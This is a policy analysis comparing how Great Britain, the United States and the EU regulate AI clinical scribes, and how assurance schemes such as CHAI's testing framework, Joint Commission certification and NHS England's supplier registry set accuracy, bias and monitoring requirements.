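The old requirement was weaker than it sounds, because Class I vendors assess themselves. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports an expert commission's conclusion that self-declaration leaves the risks and benefits of many AI products poorly understood. Incident reporting was also limited, since the Yellow Card website didn't list most of the registered suppliers when HSJ checked. The NHS has mainly lost a legal basis for making vendors monitor their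 products and report harm.

Other legal rules apply even if a transcription tool is not a medical device. In England, manufacturers of health software must meet the clinical safety standard DCB0129, and organisations that use the software must meet DCB0160. Data protection and equality law also apply.

In the letter that accompanied the guidance, NHS England and the MHRA put much of the remaining work on hospital boards. They ask boards to assure themselves of arrangements in five areas:

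| Area | Examples of what boards should have in place |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Users review and approve AI output before anyone relies on it for care |
| Local governance | A process for spotting new functions that could turn the product into a device |
| Training | Staff know what the tool can't do and that its output may be wrong |
| Risk management | Continuous monitoring, clear incident reporting, and attention to consent and automation bias |
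| Procurement | Contract rights to audit the vendor and deal with poor performance, including when the AI model changes |

The procurement item is the most useful because a hospital with those rights could demand notice of updates, which device law no longer requires. But the letter contains no measures, thresholds or deadlines, so it would be hard to enforce.

The letter also tells NHS organisations to buy scribes that can connect to their electronic records, and anticipates scribes that order medicines and tests. These functions are close to the boundary of what counts as a medical device. A scribe that enters the doctor's spoken order in a form for confirmation resembles the MHRA's non-device example, while one that decides which test the patient needs and orders it is a device.

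### The dispute over summarising

The Royal College of Physicians objects that summarising already involves judgement, because an AI scribe has to select what is important and leave out the rest. The college therefore calls these tools "inference machines" and argues that they can influence a doctor's decisions even without suggesting a diagnosis.

In Goodman and Morgan's example of possible shingles, the software made no recommendation, but its description of the patient's back pain could influence the next doctor's decision.

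The MHRA distinguishes useful documentation from medical advice. It compares a scribe with software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts. The summary may be valuable for a later decision, but its purpose is still to document the meeting. The rule is also practical, because almost anything in a medical record can influence care. If influence were enough to require regulation, a regulator might have to regulate word processors and templates.

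That comparison depends on someone checking the summary. Experts who attended the meeting can correct its summary, and the doctor who saw the patient can correct the summary of the visit, but doctors missed many errors in the experiments on clinician review. The guidance makes review a condition for keeping software outside device law, but doesn't require evidence that the review works.

The college also warns that responsibility for harm will fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals). This seems right for regulatory duties. A vendor can still be liable under its contract or for negligence, but the hospital has to find the fault and pursue the vendor itself. Anne Kinderlerer, the college's digital lead, adds that a scandal could later provoke much stricter rules. She also argues that the decision will leave the NHS with tools that can't work together.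 This is less convincing, because device status doesn't make products compatible and the letter asks hospitals to buy connected ones anyway.

In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, describes Class I status as a cautious interim position and argues that a scribe shouldn't face the same requirements as software that reads scans. The cost of registration, safety files and surveillance could push small vendors out of the market. However, device law already treats the two products differently, since a Class I scribe needs no outside certificate and diagnostic software usually does.

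techUK points out that NHS buyers can still insist on device status. A vendor whose scribe only summarises might then have to claim a medical purpose in order to register it, and the hospital would get the product in Example 7, with the same software and a bolder advertisement. A buyer would do better to put the duties it wants, such as incident reports within 15 days, into the contract.

An intermediate option would be to regulate documentation tools lightly, based on what they do rather than what the vendor's website claims. Vendors would have to register their tools, report incidents and give notice of updates. This would cost them less than full device regulation and close the gap between Examples 2 and 7.

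British law may move in that direction. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body that the MHRA set up, reported on 10 September 2026. According to HTN, it recommended updating the definition of a device, addressing the limits of self-declared Class I status, improving the Yellow Card scheme and fining manufacturers that break the rules. It also wants contracts to divide responsibilities so that frontline staff aren't left with all of them after deployment. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance doesn't change the legal definition, so the July guidance still describes the current law.

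### Documentation and decision support in the United States

American law treats simple scribes similarly, but on different grounds. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including software for a health facility's administration and software that serves as an electronic patient record. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) concludes that a tool that only transcribes clinical notes would likely fall outside FDA oversight.

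Neither exclusion fits an AI scribe perfectly. The FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for developers, lists billing, appointment schedules and business analytics as examples of administrative support. The exclusion for patient records, in the FDA's *Step 4*, covers software that stores, transfers or displays the equivalent of a paper chart, but a scribe writes part of the chart.

Congress also excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide about a patient's care. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

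1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body or tests samples.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or discharge summaries.
3. It supports a professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A scribe that transcribes speech probably meets the first condition, because the microphone isn't measuring the patient's body for a medical purpose, but one that analyzed a cough for signs of pneumonia probably wouldn't. The fourth condition excludes urgent decisions, since a doctor has little time to check the reasoning. A scribe that suggests sepsis in an emergency room could be a device, while one that lists possible causes of a long-standing headache, with reasons, might not be.

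The FDA also says it won't enforce device requirements for some software that fails the third condition, a policy called enforcement discretion. The policy applies when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, says this softens the 2022 policy. One of the FDA's examples is similar to a scribe. It summarises a radiologist's written findings and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation for the radiologist to review. The policy doesn't apply if the software analyses the image itself.

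The US is therefore more permissive than Britain about scribes that go beyond note-taking. A scribe that offers a doctor several diagnoses with reasons is a device under the MHRA's examples but may go unregulated in the US. But the FDA does regard software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, which could affect a scribe that writes its own after-visit advice.

Vendors still have to interpret much of this themselves. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) notes that, apart from the radiology example, the FDA hasn't addressed the range of documentation tools now entering clinics.

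A product built on a language model can obtain FDA clearance as a medical device. McGuireWoods, another law firm, reports that UpDoc announced FDA clearance in June 2026 for software in which language models deal directly with patients. Device makers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance, stating what they will modify and how they will assess it. An ordinary scribe vendor doesn't have to give the FDA such a plan, even though its updates can alter every note.

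The FDA may revise its approach to generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions about topics such as testing before sale and monitoring afterwards, and it took comments until 19 October. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The discussion paper concerns medical devices, so a new framework might not change the rules for ordinary AI scribes.

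### Federal transparency rules

A separate federal programme certifies electronic health records. Since January 2025, it has required companies with certified records to give users information about the predictive decision-support tools they supply. This information, often called a model card, covers a tool's intended use, its training data, and how the developer tested its accuracy and fairness.

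Such a card would help a hospital plan a bias audit, but many scribes fall outside the rule. The rule binds the company that sells the certified record, so an independent scribe vendor has no direct duty. It also doesn't cover a plain transcript, which isn't a prediction or recommendation. A summary from the record company's own scribe might be covered, because the rule extends to software that produces an "analysis" to support decisions. Where the rule applies, it requires disclosure but sets no minimum score.

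The health department proposed in December 2025 to repeal the model-card requirements as part of a wider cut in certification rules. A hospital should check whether the repeal has taken effect before it relies on receiving a card, and should require the same information in its contract either way.

### Anti-discrimination law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes, which include nearly all American hospitals. Since May 2025, a 2024 regulation has also required providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their "patient care decision support tools" use characteristics such as race or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

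The regulation covers tools that support clinical decisions, and the health department explained that it doesn't cover administrative ones. This raises the same question about scribes as the British dispute. A hospital could argue that a scribe only does paperwork, but a patient could reply that the next doctor relies on the note.

The general ban on discrimination applies whichever of them is right. A hospital that knows its scribe makes three times as many serious errors for patients with a speech disorder, and keeps using it unchanged for those patients, would be in a weak position even if the scribe were purely administrative. But the law doesn't define an acceptable gap between groups, so an unequal error rate wouldn't by itself prove discrimination. A hospital that has audited the scribe and acted on the result can at least show reasonable efforts.

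Section 1557 requires a qualified human translator to review any machine translation a provider uses for a text where accuracy is essential. If an AI scribe drafts discharge instructions in Spanish, the signature of a doctor who speaks only English would therefore not be enough.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics, including race and disability. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check properly whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't release the police from their duty. An NHS trust that accepts a scribe vendor's refusal to share test results could face the same argument.

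### The European Union

EU device law also depends on intended purpose, but it places software in higher classes than British law does. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least Class IIa and needs outside certification. This rule applies only to products that already count as devices, so it doesn't make a plain summariser a device. EU device rules also apply in Northern Ireland, so a vendor could meet the British rules with a self-declared Class I product and still need a certificate to sell it there.

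The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs outside certification, which generally means Class IIa or above. Several of these duties match the requirements for scribes in earlier sections. The vendor must examine its data for bias, keep monitoring the system, and design it so that the people overseeing it stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

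These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted set their start date as 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 August 2028. A month later, the Commission proposed changes to device law that would stop most of the high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices. Vendors need to check whether either proposal has become law before they plan around these dates.

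An ordinary scribe isn't a medical device, so the high-risk duties usually wouldn't apply to it, whenever they take effect. From August 2026, the Act also requires that people know when they are interacting with AI, but this probably won't help patients much, because a scribe listens to them without conversing with them. Patients' right to know about the recording comes mainly from data protection law.

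### What the law makes binding

In the table, "devices" means scribes that count as medical devices, and "high-risk AI" refers to the EU duties that have yet to start.

| Requirement | Great Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evidence before use | Devices; in England, safety standards also cover other health software | Devices | Devices, with outside certification from Class IIa |
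| Monitoring after launch | Devices; in England, safety standards also cover other health software | Devices | Devices and high-risk AI |
| Bias checks | Public bodies must consider unequal effects, with no set test | Reasonable efforts for decision-support tools; coverage of scribes is arguable | High-risk AI |
| Clinician review | Professional duty; a scribe that acts without review can become a device | Professional duty; decision support must allow a check to stay outside device law | Professional duty; human oversight for high-risk AI |
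| Notice and permission | Data protection law and the duty of confidentiality | Mostly state recording and disclosure laws | Data protection law and national rules |
| A working alternative after refusal | No specific rule | No specific federal rule | No specific rule |
| Vendor's incident reports to a regulator | Devices | Devices | Devices and high-risk AI |
| Full per-encounter record | No specific rule | No specific federal rule | Only system logs, for high-risk AI |

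## How existing assurance schemes compare

Where the law sets no rule, a hospital can turn to an assurance scheme. Some schemes assess the hospital, while others assess the vendor's documents or the tool in use. They also differ in who carries out the assessment and what happens to anyone who fails.

### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced that it would develop AI guidance and a certification programme with CHAI, and that the work would reach over 80% of US health organisations. The guidance followed in September and has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training.

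The guidance from Joint Commission and CHAI covers how hospitals manage AI, not whether any product works. They ask hospitals to test tools on local data and keep monitoring them, but specify no metric or limit. They also say hospitals should notify patients "when appropriate" and obtain consent "where and when relevant". *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) argues that those qualifiers leave the hard questions open, since doctors don't ask permission for each device they use. Consent is an easier question for AI scribes than for most tools, because scribes record the patient's voice.

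No outside body checks whether hospitals follow the guidance. Hospitals need accreditation to bill public and private insurers, but when Palmieri's team wrote, the Joint Commission had not made the guidance part of its accreditation requirements. Ignoring it could still be expensive in court, because judges expect hospitals to take reasonable care and may look to respected organisations to decide what that means. A doctor sued over an AI scribe's error could cite the guidance to argue that the hospital should have tested the product. This would put hospitals that can't afford to comply in a difficult position, though Palmieri's team expects some courts to consider their resources.

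The Joint Commission's certification programme opened in June 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, it is voluntary and open to organisations that the Joint Commission doesn't accredit. Its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. The Joint Commission certifies organisations, not their tools, so a certified hospital could still use a poor AI scribe until its own monitoring exposed the problem. Because the programme is voluntary, a hospital that fails loses only the certificate and what it spent on applying.

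A few days before the launch, CHAI published governance playbooks to show hospitals how to reach the standard. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that more than 100 health organisations, including community health centres, helped develop them. The playbooks cover eight subjects, among them AI policy, risk assessment, data management and outside suppliers. Each hospital interprets them for its own circumstances.

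### CHAI's testing framework for AI scribes

CHAI's testing framework is much more specific because it covers only AI scribes. A work group of people who build, buy and use scribes compiled it, and CHAI's *Ambient AI* names the organisations that deploy scribes as its main audience. The framework contains 29 metrics, from word error rates to the cost of each additional year of healthy life. The vendor or the hospital measures performance, and the hospital decides what consequences the vendor will face for a bad result.

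Only five of the 29 metrics have a stated action threshold and response. Three concern gaps in word error rate between groups of speakers, and two concern errors in notes. For instance, any error in a final note that could cause moderate or severe harm should lead to a safety review and an analysis of its cause.

The effect of CHAI's rule depends on how many final notes a hospital reviews. Suppose clinicians sign 4,000 AI-drafted notes a month, 5.3% of the drafts contain a serious error, as at UC Davis, and clinicians catch 80% of these errors. About 42 serious errors would then reach the record every month. Reviewers who read 100 final notes would find about one of them, and a hospital that read none would have nothing to investigate. CHAI doesn't set a minimum number of notes to review, so the hospital that checks least could appear to have the fewest errors.

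### NHS England's guidance and supplier registry

NHS England's adoption guidance, now in its third version, relies on two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for vendors and DCB0160 for deployers. Under DCB0160, the deployer appoints a clinical safety officer, lists the hazards in a log and writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. For example, a hospital would log an omitted allergy as a hazard, recording how it could harm a patient and what the hospital does to prevent it.

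The deployer also chooses its own measures of accuracy. NHS England gives 99.9% as an example target for system availability, but it offers no figure for accuracy. It does ask organisations to monitor whether any group of patients hesitates to seek care because they object to scribes, a useful check that the American schemes lack. A pilot must meet the same requirements as a full launch and can last at most four months.

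Most of the checking is internal. A deployer that lacks the expertise can ask for help from its integrated care board, the NHS body that plans services for its area. Care Quality Commission inspectors may check whether a hospital has trained its staff and set up incident reporting. The main penalty for a vendor is lost business, because NHS England tells organisations not to contract with suppliers that don't meet national and local requirements.

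HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026) lists patients' rights to object to the processing of their data, to have errors corrected, and to ask an organisation to erase the data or restrict its use.

The supplier registry is a separate scheme that collects vendors' documents. It opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers, according to NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), and had 30 by October. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) lists what a vendor submits: safety paperwork, prices, evidence of benefit in the NHS, an account of the product's accuracy and bias, and a signed declaration. The vendor also sends recorded demonstrations of up to three minutes for each feature. Procurement staff check that nothing is missing, and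 a vendor can correct and resubmit an application that falls short.

The registry process doesn't measure accuracy, although NHS England's announcement said the software produces transcripts and summaries "accurately". In this respect the registry is weaker than Ontario's procurement test, which at least required every vendor's software to process the same two recordings. A hospital comparing two suppliers on the registry has to rely on what each vendor wrote about itself.

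### FAIR-AI and the maturity model

Researchers at a large American health system designed a review process called FAIR-AI (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*). They reviewed earlier frameworks, interviewed patients, clinicians, managers and developers, and then held a design workshop.

A manager who wanted an AI scribe would first fill in a form stating the problem, the expected benefits and the worst that could happen. A reviewer trained in data science would screen the tool with a short checklist for low-risk products. If it didn't pass the screening, a longer review would examine its performance, fairness and usefulness. The reviewer would then rate the tool as low, moderate or high risk for that particular use and attach a monitoring plan and a label for its users. Difficult cases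 would go to a committee with the power to act, so the health system may not use a tool that fails.

Hospitals can measure an AI scribe's omissions and harmful errors using a list of key facts for each visit, as Anderson's team did. Wells and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about scribes when they write that traditional validation is often impossible for generative AI and suggest relying on expert review and users' feedback.

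Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, reviewed frameworks published between 2019 and 2024. The number of frameworks is given as 35 in the abstract but 29 in the results section. Seven of these covered at least six of the seven areas the team considered necessary, such as organisational structure, validation and monitoring. Most were suited to large academic centres with specialists in data science, statistics and hospital computing.

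To help smaller organisations, Hussein's team created the Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA). It has five levels, from "Initial/Ad Hoc" to "Leading", so that a hospital can rate itself and choose a realistic next step. Nobody else checks the rating, and a low one carries no penalty. A second review, *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, examined 19 studies and also proposed its own model.

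### What each scheme requires

In the table, a principle is a duty with no measure attached. A metric gives the hospital something to count or a condition to meet, and a threshold also specifies a response to a bad result. A dash means the scheme's main requirements don't mention the subject.

| Scheme | Accuracy | Monitoring | Bias | Clinician review | Notice | Refusal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
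| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Principle | Principle | Principle | Principle, in passing | Principle | Silent | Principle |
| Joint Commission certification, with CHAI's playbooks | Principle | Principle | Principle | — | Principle | — | — |
| CHAI testing framework | Threshold | Metric | Threshold | Metric | Metric | Principle | Metric |
| NHS England guidance and safety standards | Principle | Principle | Principle | Principle | Principle | Principle | Principle |
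| NHS supplier registry | Vendor's account | Vendor's account | Vendor's account | — | — | — | — |
| FAIR-AI | Principle | Principle | Principle | Principle | Principle | — | Principle |
| HAIRA | Principle | Principle | Principle | — | — | — | Principle |

The schemes give the least attention to patients' refusal of AI transcription. CHAI asks for an opt-out or consent process and a record of any exceptions, and NHS England wants patients to have the chance to object. Neither asks a hospital to prove that it has another way to write the clinical note, or to check whether patients who refuse get shorter visits.

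CHAI's testing framework is the only scheme that gives numerical measures for most subjects, but it is voluntary. England's safety standards are compulsory but let each organisation choose its own measures. A hospital could combine the two by including CHAI's measures in a DCB0160 safety case and setting limits based on its own notes.

### Grading risk by function or by consequence

Hospitals can't check every AI tool equally often, so each scheme needs a way to rank them. The Joint Commission and CHAI rank tools by function, recommending more frequent checks for those that inform clinical decisions, while those that help with administration or documentation "can be checked periodically".

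CHAI's own framework for scribes instead recommends continuous monitoring, because tests before launch don't reliably predict how a tool will behave in use. The two documents don't flatly contradict each other, since "periodically" could mean every month, and under the joint guidance, hospitals should first ask how close a tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong. But a busy manager could easily read the sentence about documentation and schedule one check a year.

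Ranking tools by function is quick, and two hospitals will usually put the same product in the same group. It also takes into account that a clinician reviews a draft note before it affects the patient. A hospital that ranked tools only by possible consequences might rate nearly all of them as dangerous, since even a booking system can delay a cancer diagnosis. Its staff would then have no basis for deciding what to check first.

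However, errors in notes reach treatment decisions too. A scribe that writes "continue" instead of "stop" beside a drug gives the next doctor a treatment instruction, whatever category the software belongs to. Scribes also process far more visits than most decision-support tools. Apart from the 5.3% from UC Davis, the figures in this comparison are invented:

| | Decision-support tool | AI scribe |
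|---|---|---|
| Outputs per month | 200 recommendations | 4,000 notes |
| Seriously wrong | 5% (10) | 5.3% (212) |
| Missed by the doctor | 30% (3) | 20% (42) |
| Lead to wrong treatment | All 3 | One in 20 (2) |

In this example, a single scribe error is much less likely to cause harm than a single error by the other tool, but the two tools harm similar numbers of patients. Ranking them by function would mean checking the scribe rarely and the other tool often.

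Wells and colleagues come closer to ranking by consequence, because the FAIR-AI form includes a description of the worst case and the reviewer rates each tool for a specific use. They criticise the EU AI Act for defining "high-risk" too rigidly, when the risk depends on the tool, its use and the amount of human oversight. The weakness of their approach is that it relies on judgement. A manager who wants the scribe also describes its worst case, and may not consider that it could miss an allergy.

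A hospital could use function to sort its tools quickly and then let the likely harm decide how often to check each one. If *n* is the number of notes signed each month, *d* is the increase in the serious-error rate that the hospital is worried about, and *H* is the largest number of extra serious errors it would tolerate before a check, the longest acceptable interval in months is

*T* = *H* / (*n* × *d*)

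Suppose a bad update raises the share of final notes with a serious error by one percentage point. At 4,000 notes a month, that adds 40 errors a month, or 480 between annual checks. A hospital that would tolerate no more than 40 extra errors between checks has to check monthly. A clinic with three doctors and about 416 AI-drafted notes a month would take nearly ten months to reach 40 extra errors, though it might reasonably set a lower limit. The formula shows only how often to check, and each check must still include enough notes to detect the change.

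### The cost for small hospitals

Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues doubt that many of them could run an independent bias audit. They cite research on hospitals using any kind of AI, in which 61% had tested a tool's accuracy locally and 44% had tested for bias with their own data. Small hospitals are more likely to buy a standard product and trust the vendor.

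The cost of checking falls unevenly because an audit of a given precision takes about as many hours in a small clinic as in a large hospital. Reading 100 notes a month against their recordings, at 15 minutes each, takes 300 hours a year. If each doctor saves 21 minutes a day, as in the Wisconsin trial, and works 250 days a year:

| | Three-doctor clinic | Hospital with 29 doctors using the scribe |
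|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted notes per month | About 416 | About 4,000 |
| Time the scribe saves per year | 263 hours | 2,538 hours |
| Time the audit takes per year | 300 hours | 300 hours |
| Share of the saving used up | 114% | 12% |

The audit would take the clinic more time than the scribe saved, so the clinic would be better off dropping one of them, and it would probably drop the audit.

The schemes make some allowance for small organisations. The Joint Commission and CHAI tell hospitals to use their existing quality and safety teams, and HAIRA sets small organisations an achievable target. But a lower level of governance doesn't make an AI scribe more accurate, and a missed allergy can harm a patient at a small hospital just as badly as at a large one.

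It would be better for hospitals to share the work of testing. Palmieri and colleagues compare assessing AI with licensing doctors. A hospital doesn't assess every new doctor's competence from scratch because a state agency has already done so, but no such agency exists for AI. Canvas's tests of its Hyperscribe agent give an idea of the savings. Shah and colleagues estimate that a scoring rubric written by a clinician costs about $29.50, or roughly $100 per hour of work. At that rate, the 919 hours that clinicians spent on the project cost about $92,000, in addition to about $25,000 for computing. If fifty hospitals each repeated the clinicians' work, they would spend $4.6 million on it in total. If they shared one set of cases, each would need only a small local check of its rooms, templates and speakers.

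### CHAI's closeness to industry

CHAI is a non-profit founded by clinicians, but its members include technology companies. It once proposed a network of private laboratories that would test AI products for hospitals. According to Palmieri and colleagues, the Biden administration favoured this approach and the Trump administration opposes it. Critics fear that a coalition with so many companies could protect the dominant vendors and act as a regulator without public accountability.

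Some of CHAI's choices fit this concern. CHAI and the Joint Commission defend voluntary incident reporting partly by arguing that it avoids "stifling regulatory burden". CHAI's framework for scribes also includes benchmarks for business results, such as a 5.8% rise in each clinician's billable work.

On the other hand, companies know how their products fail, and a framework written without them might miss important faults. Several of CHAI's requirements are also inconvenient for vendors, such as limits on training with clinical data and proof of retention periods, so the content is better than the objection implies. The risk is greater with laboratories that test products, because a vendor that helps fund or run one has a direct interest in the result. Hospitals should ask who pays for a test and whether the tester can publish a failure.

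### What self-certification proves

A listing on the NHS registry shows that a vendor submitted the required documents and signed a declaration. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* acknowledges this and leaves all assurance and purchasing decisions to local organisations. The registry still saves them work, because they can read the evidence in one place instead of requesting it from 30 companies. The signed declaration may also help a hospital in a dispute if the vendor's claims prove false.

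Problems arise when people treat the registry as an approval. *AVT* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, suggests that manufacturers may want to stay on the registry because it helps them show compliance. A buyer with little time could also take a listing as evidence of compliance and skip its own tests. This risk matters more now that simple scribes no longer need medical device registration.

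The Joint Commission's certificate is stronger in one way, because an outside body awards it, but it covers the hospital's management and not the AI scribe. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* describes one product standard, British Standard BS30440, which specifies the evidence needed to validate health-care AI from conception to monitoring in use. NHS England could strengthen its registry more simply by sending every supplier the same unseen recordings, scoring the notes and publishing the results.

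### Thresholds that go out of date

Numerical limits in a standard can soon become too lenient. CHAI's reference point of 3.0 harmful errors per case comes from scribes tested by 2025. Hyperscribe's scores rose sharply when it moved to newer models, so a limit based on the older version would hardly constrain the new one. Standards can also cite rules that no longer apply. CHAI's *Ambient AI* still says that NHS England requires scribes that summarise to have at least Class I device registration, a requirement NHS England dropped in July 2026.

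A benchmark can also be wrong from the start if it comes from one study. CHAI's benchmark for burnout is a fall of at least 0.44 points, which is the average result of the Wisconsin trial. If a scribe worked equally well at another hospital, the measured fall would still be smaller than 0.44 points about half the time by chance.

CHAI says its benchmarks are reference points, which each hospital should adjust to its own baseline and revisit as its use of the tool changes. This keeps the benchmarks from going out of date, but it also lets a hospital with poor notes set itself an easy target. A standard could instead fix the measurement method and the required response to poor results, and give each number an expiry date. Some limits, such as "no missed allergies in the acceptance test", can stay without one, because missing a penicillin allergy will be as dangerous in 2030 as it is now.

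### Whether certification improves care

Hospitals have had only about six months to obtain the Joint Commission's certificate, too little time to expect evidence that it prevents harm. Shah and colleagues say that the papers on FAIR-AI and HAIRA contain no operational data from deployed tools, so those papers can't show whether hospitals that follow either scheme have safer notes.

Canvas's experience with Hyperscribe comes closest to testing governance in practice, but the results are ambiguous. Fixes based on clinicians' feedback nearly ended some complaints, but the first rounds of changes to the software's instructions and structure did not change its median score. Shah's team attributes the later jump mainly to better underlying models. Governance allowed the company to measure that improvement and confirm that it was safe to release, but a vendor with no such programme could have gained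 most of the same improvement.

A fair study of certification would compare serious errors in signed notes before and after hospitals were certified, and over the same period in similar hospitals that hadn't applied. Without the second group, certification could appear to work because careful hospitals are more likely to apply. To detect a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 notes from each group in each period, and more if many came from the same doctors.

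Few people seem to be collecting such data. HTN's report on the start of HSSIB's investigation quoted the investigators' finding that national work on scribes had focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients. A certifying body could change this by requiring hospitals to submit their error rates, with the number of notes reviewed, at each renewal.
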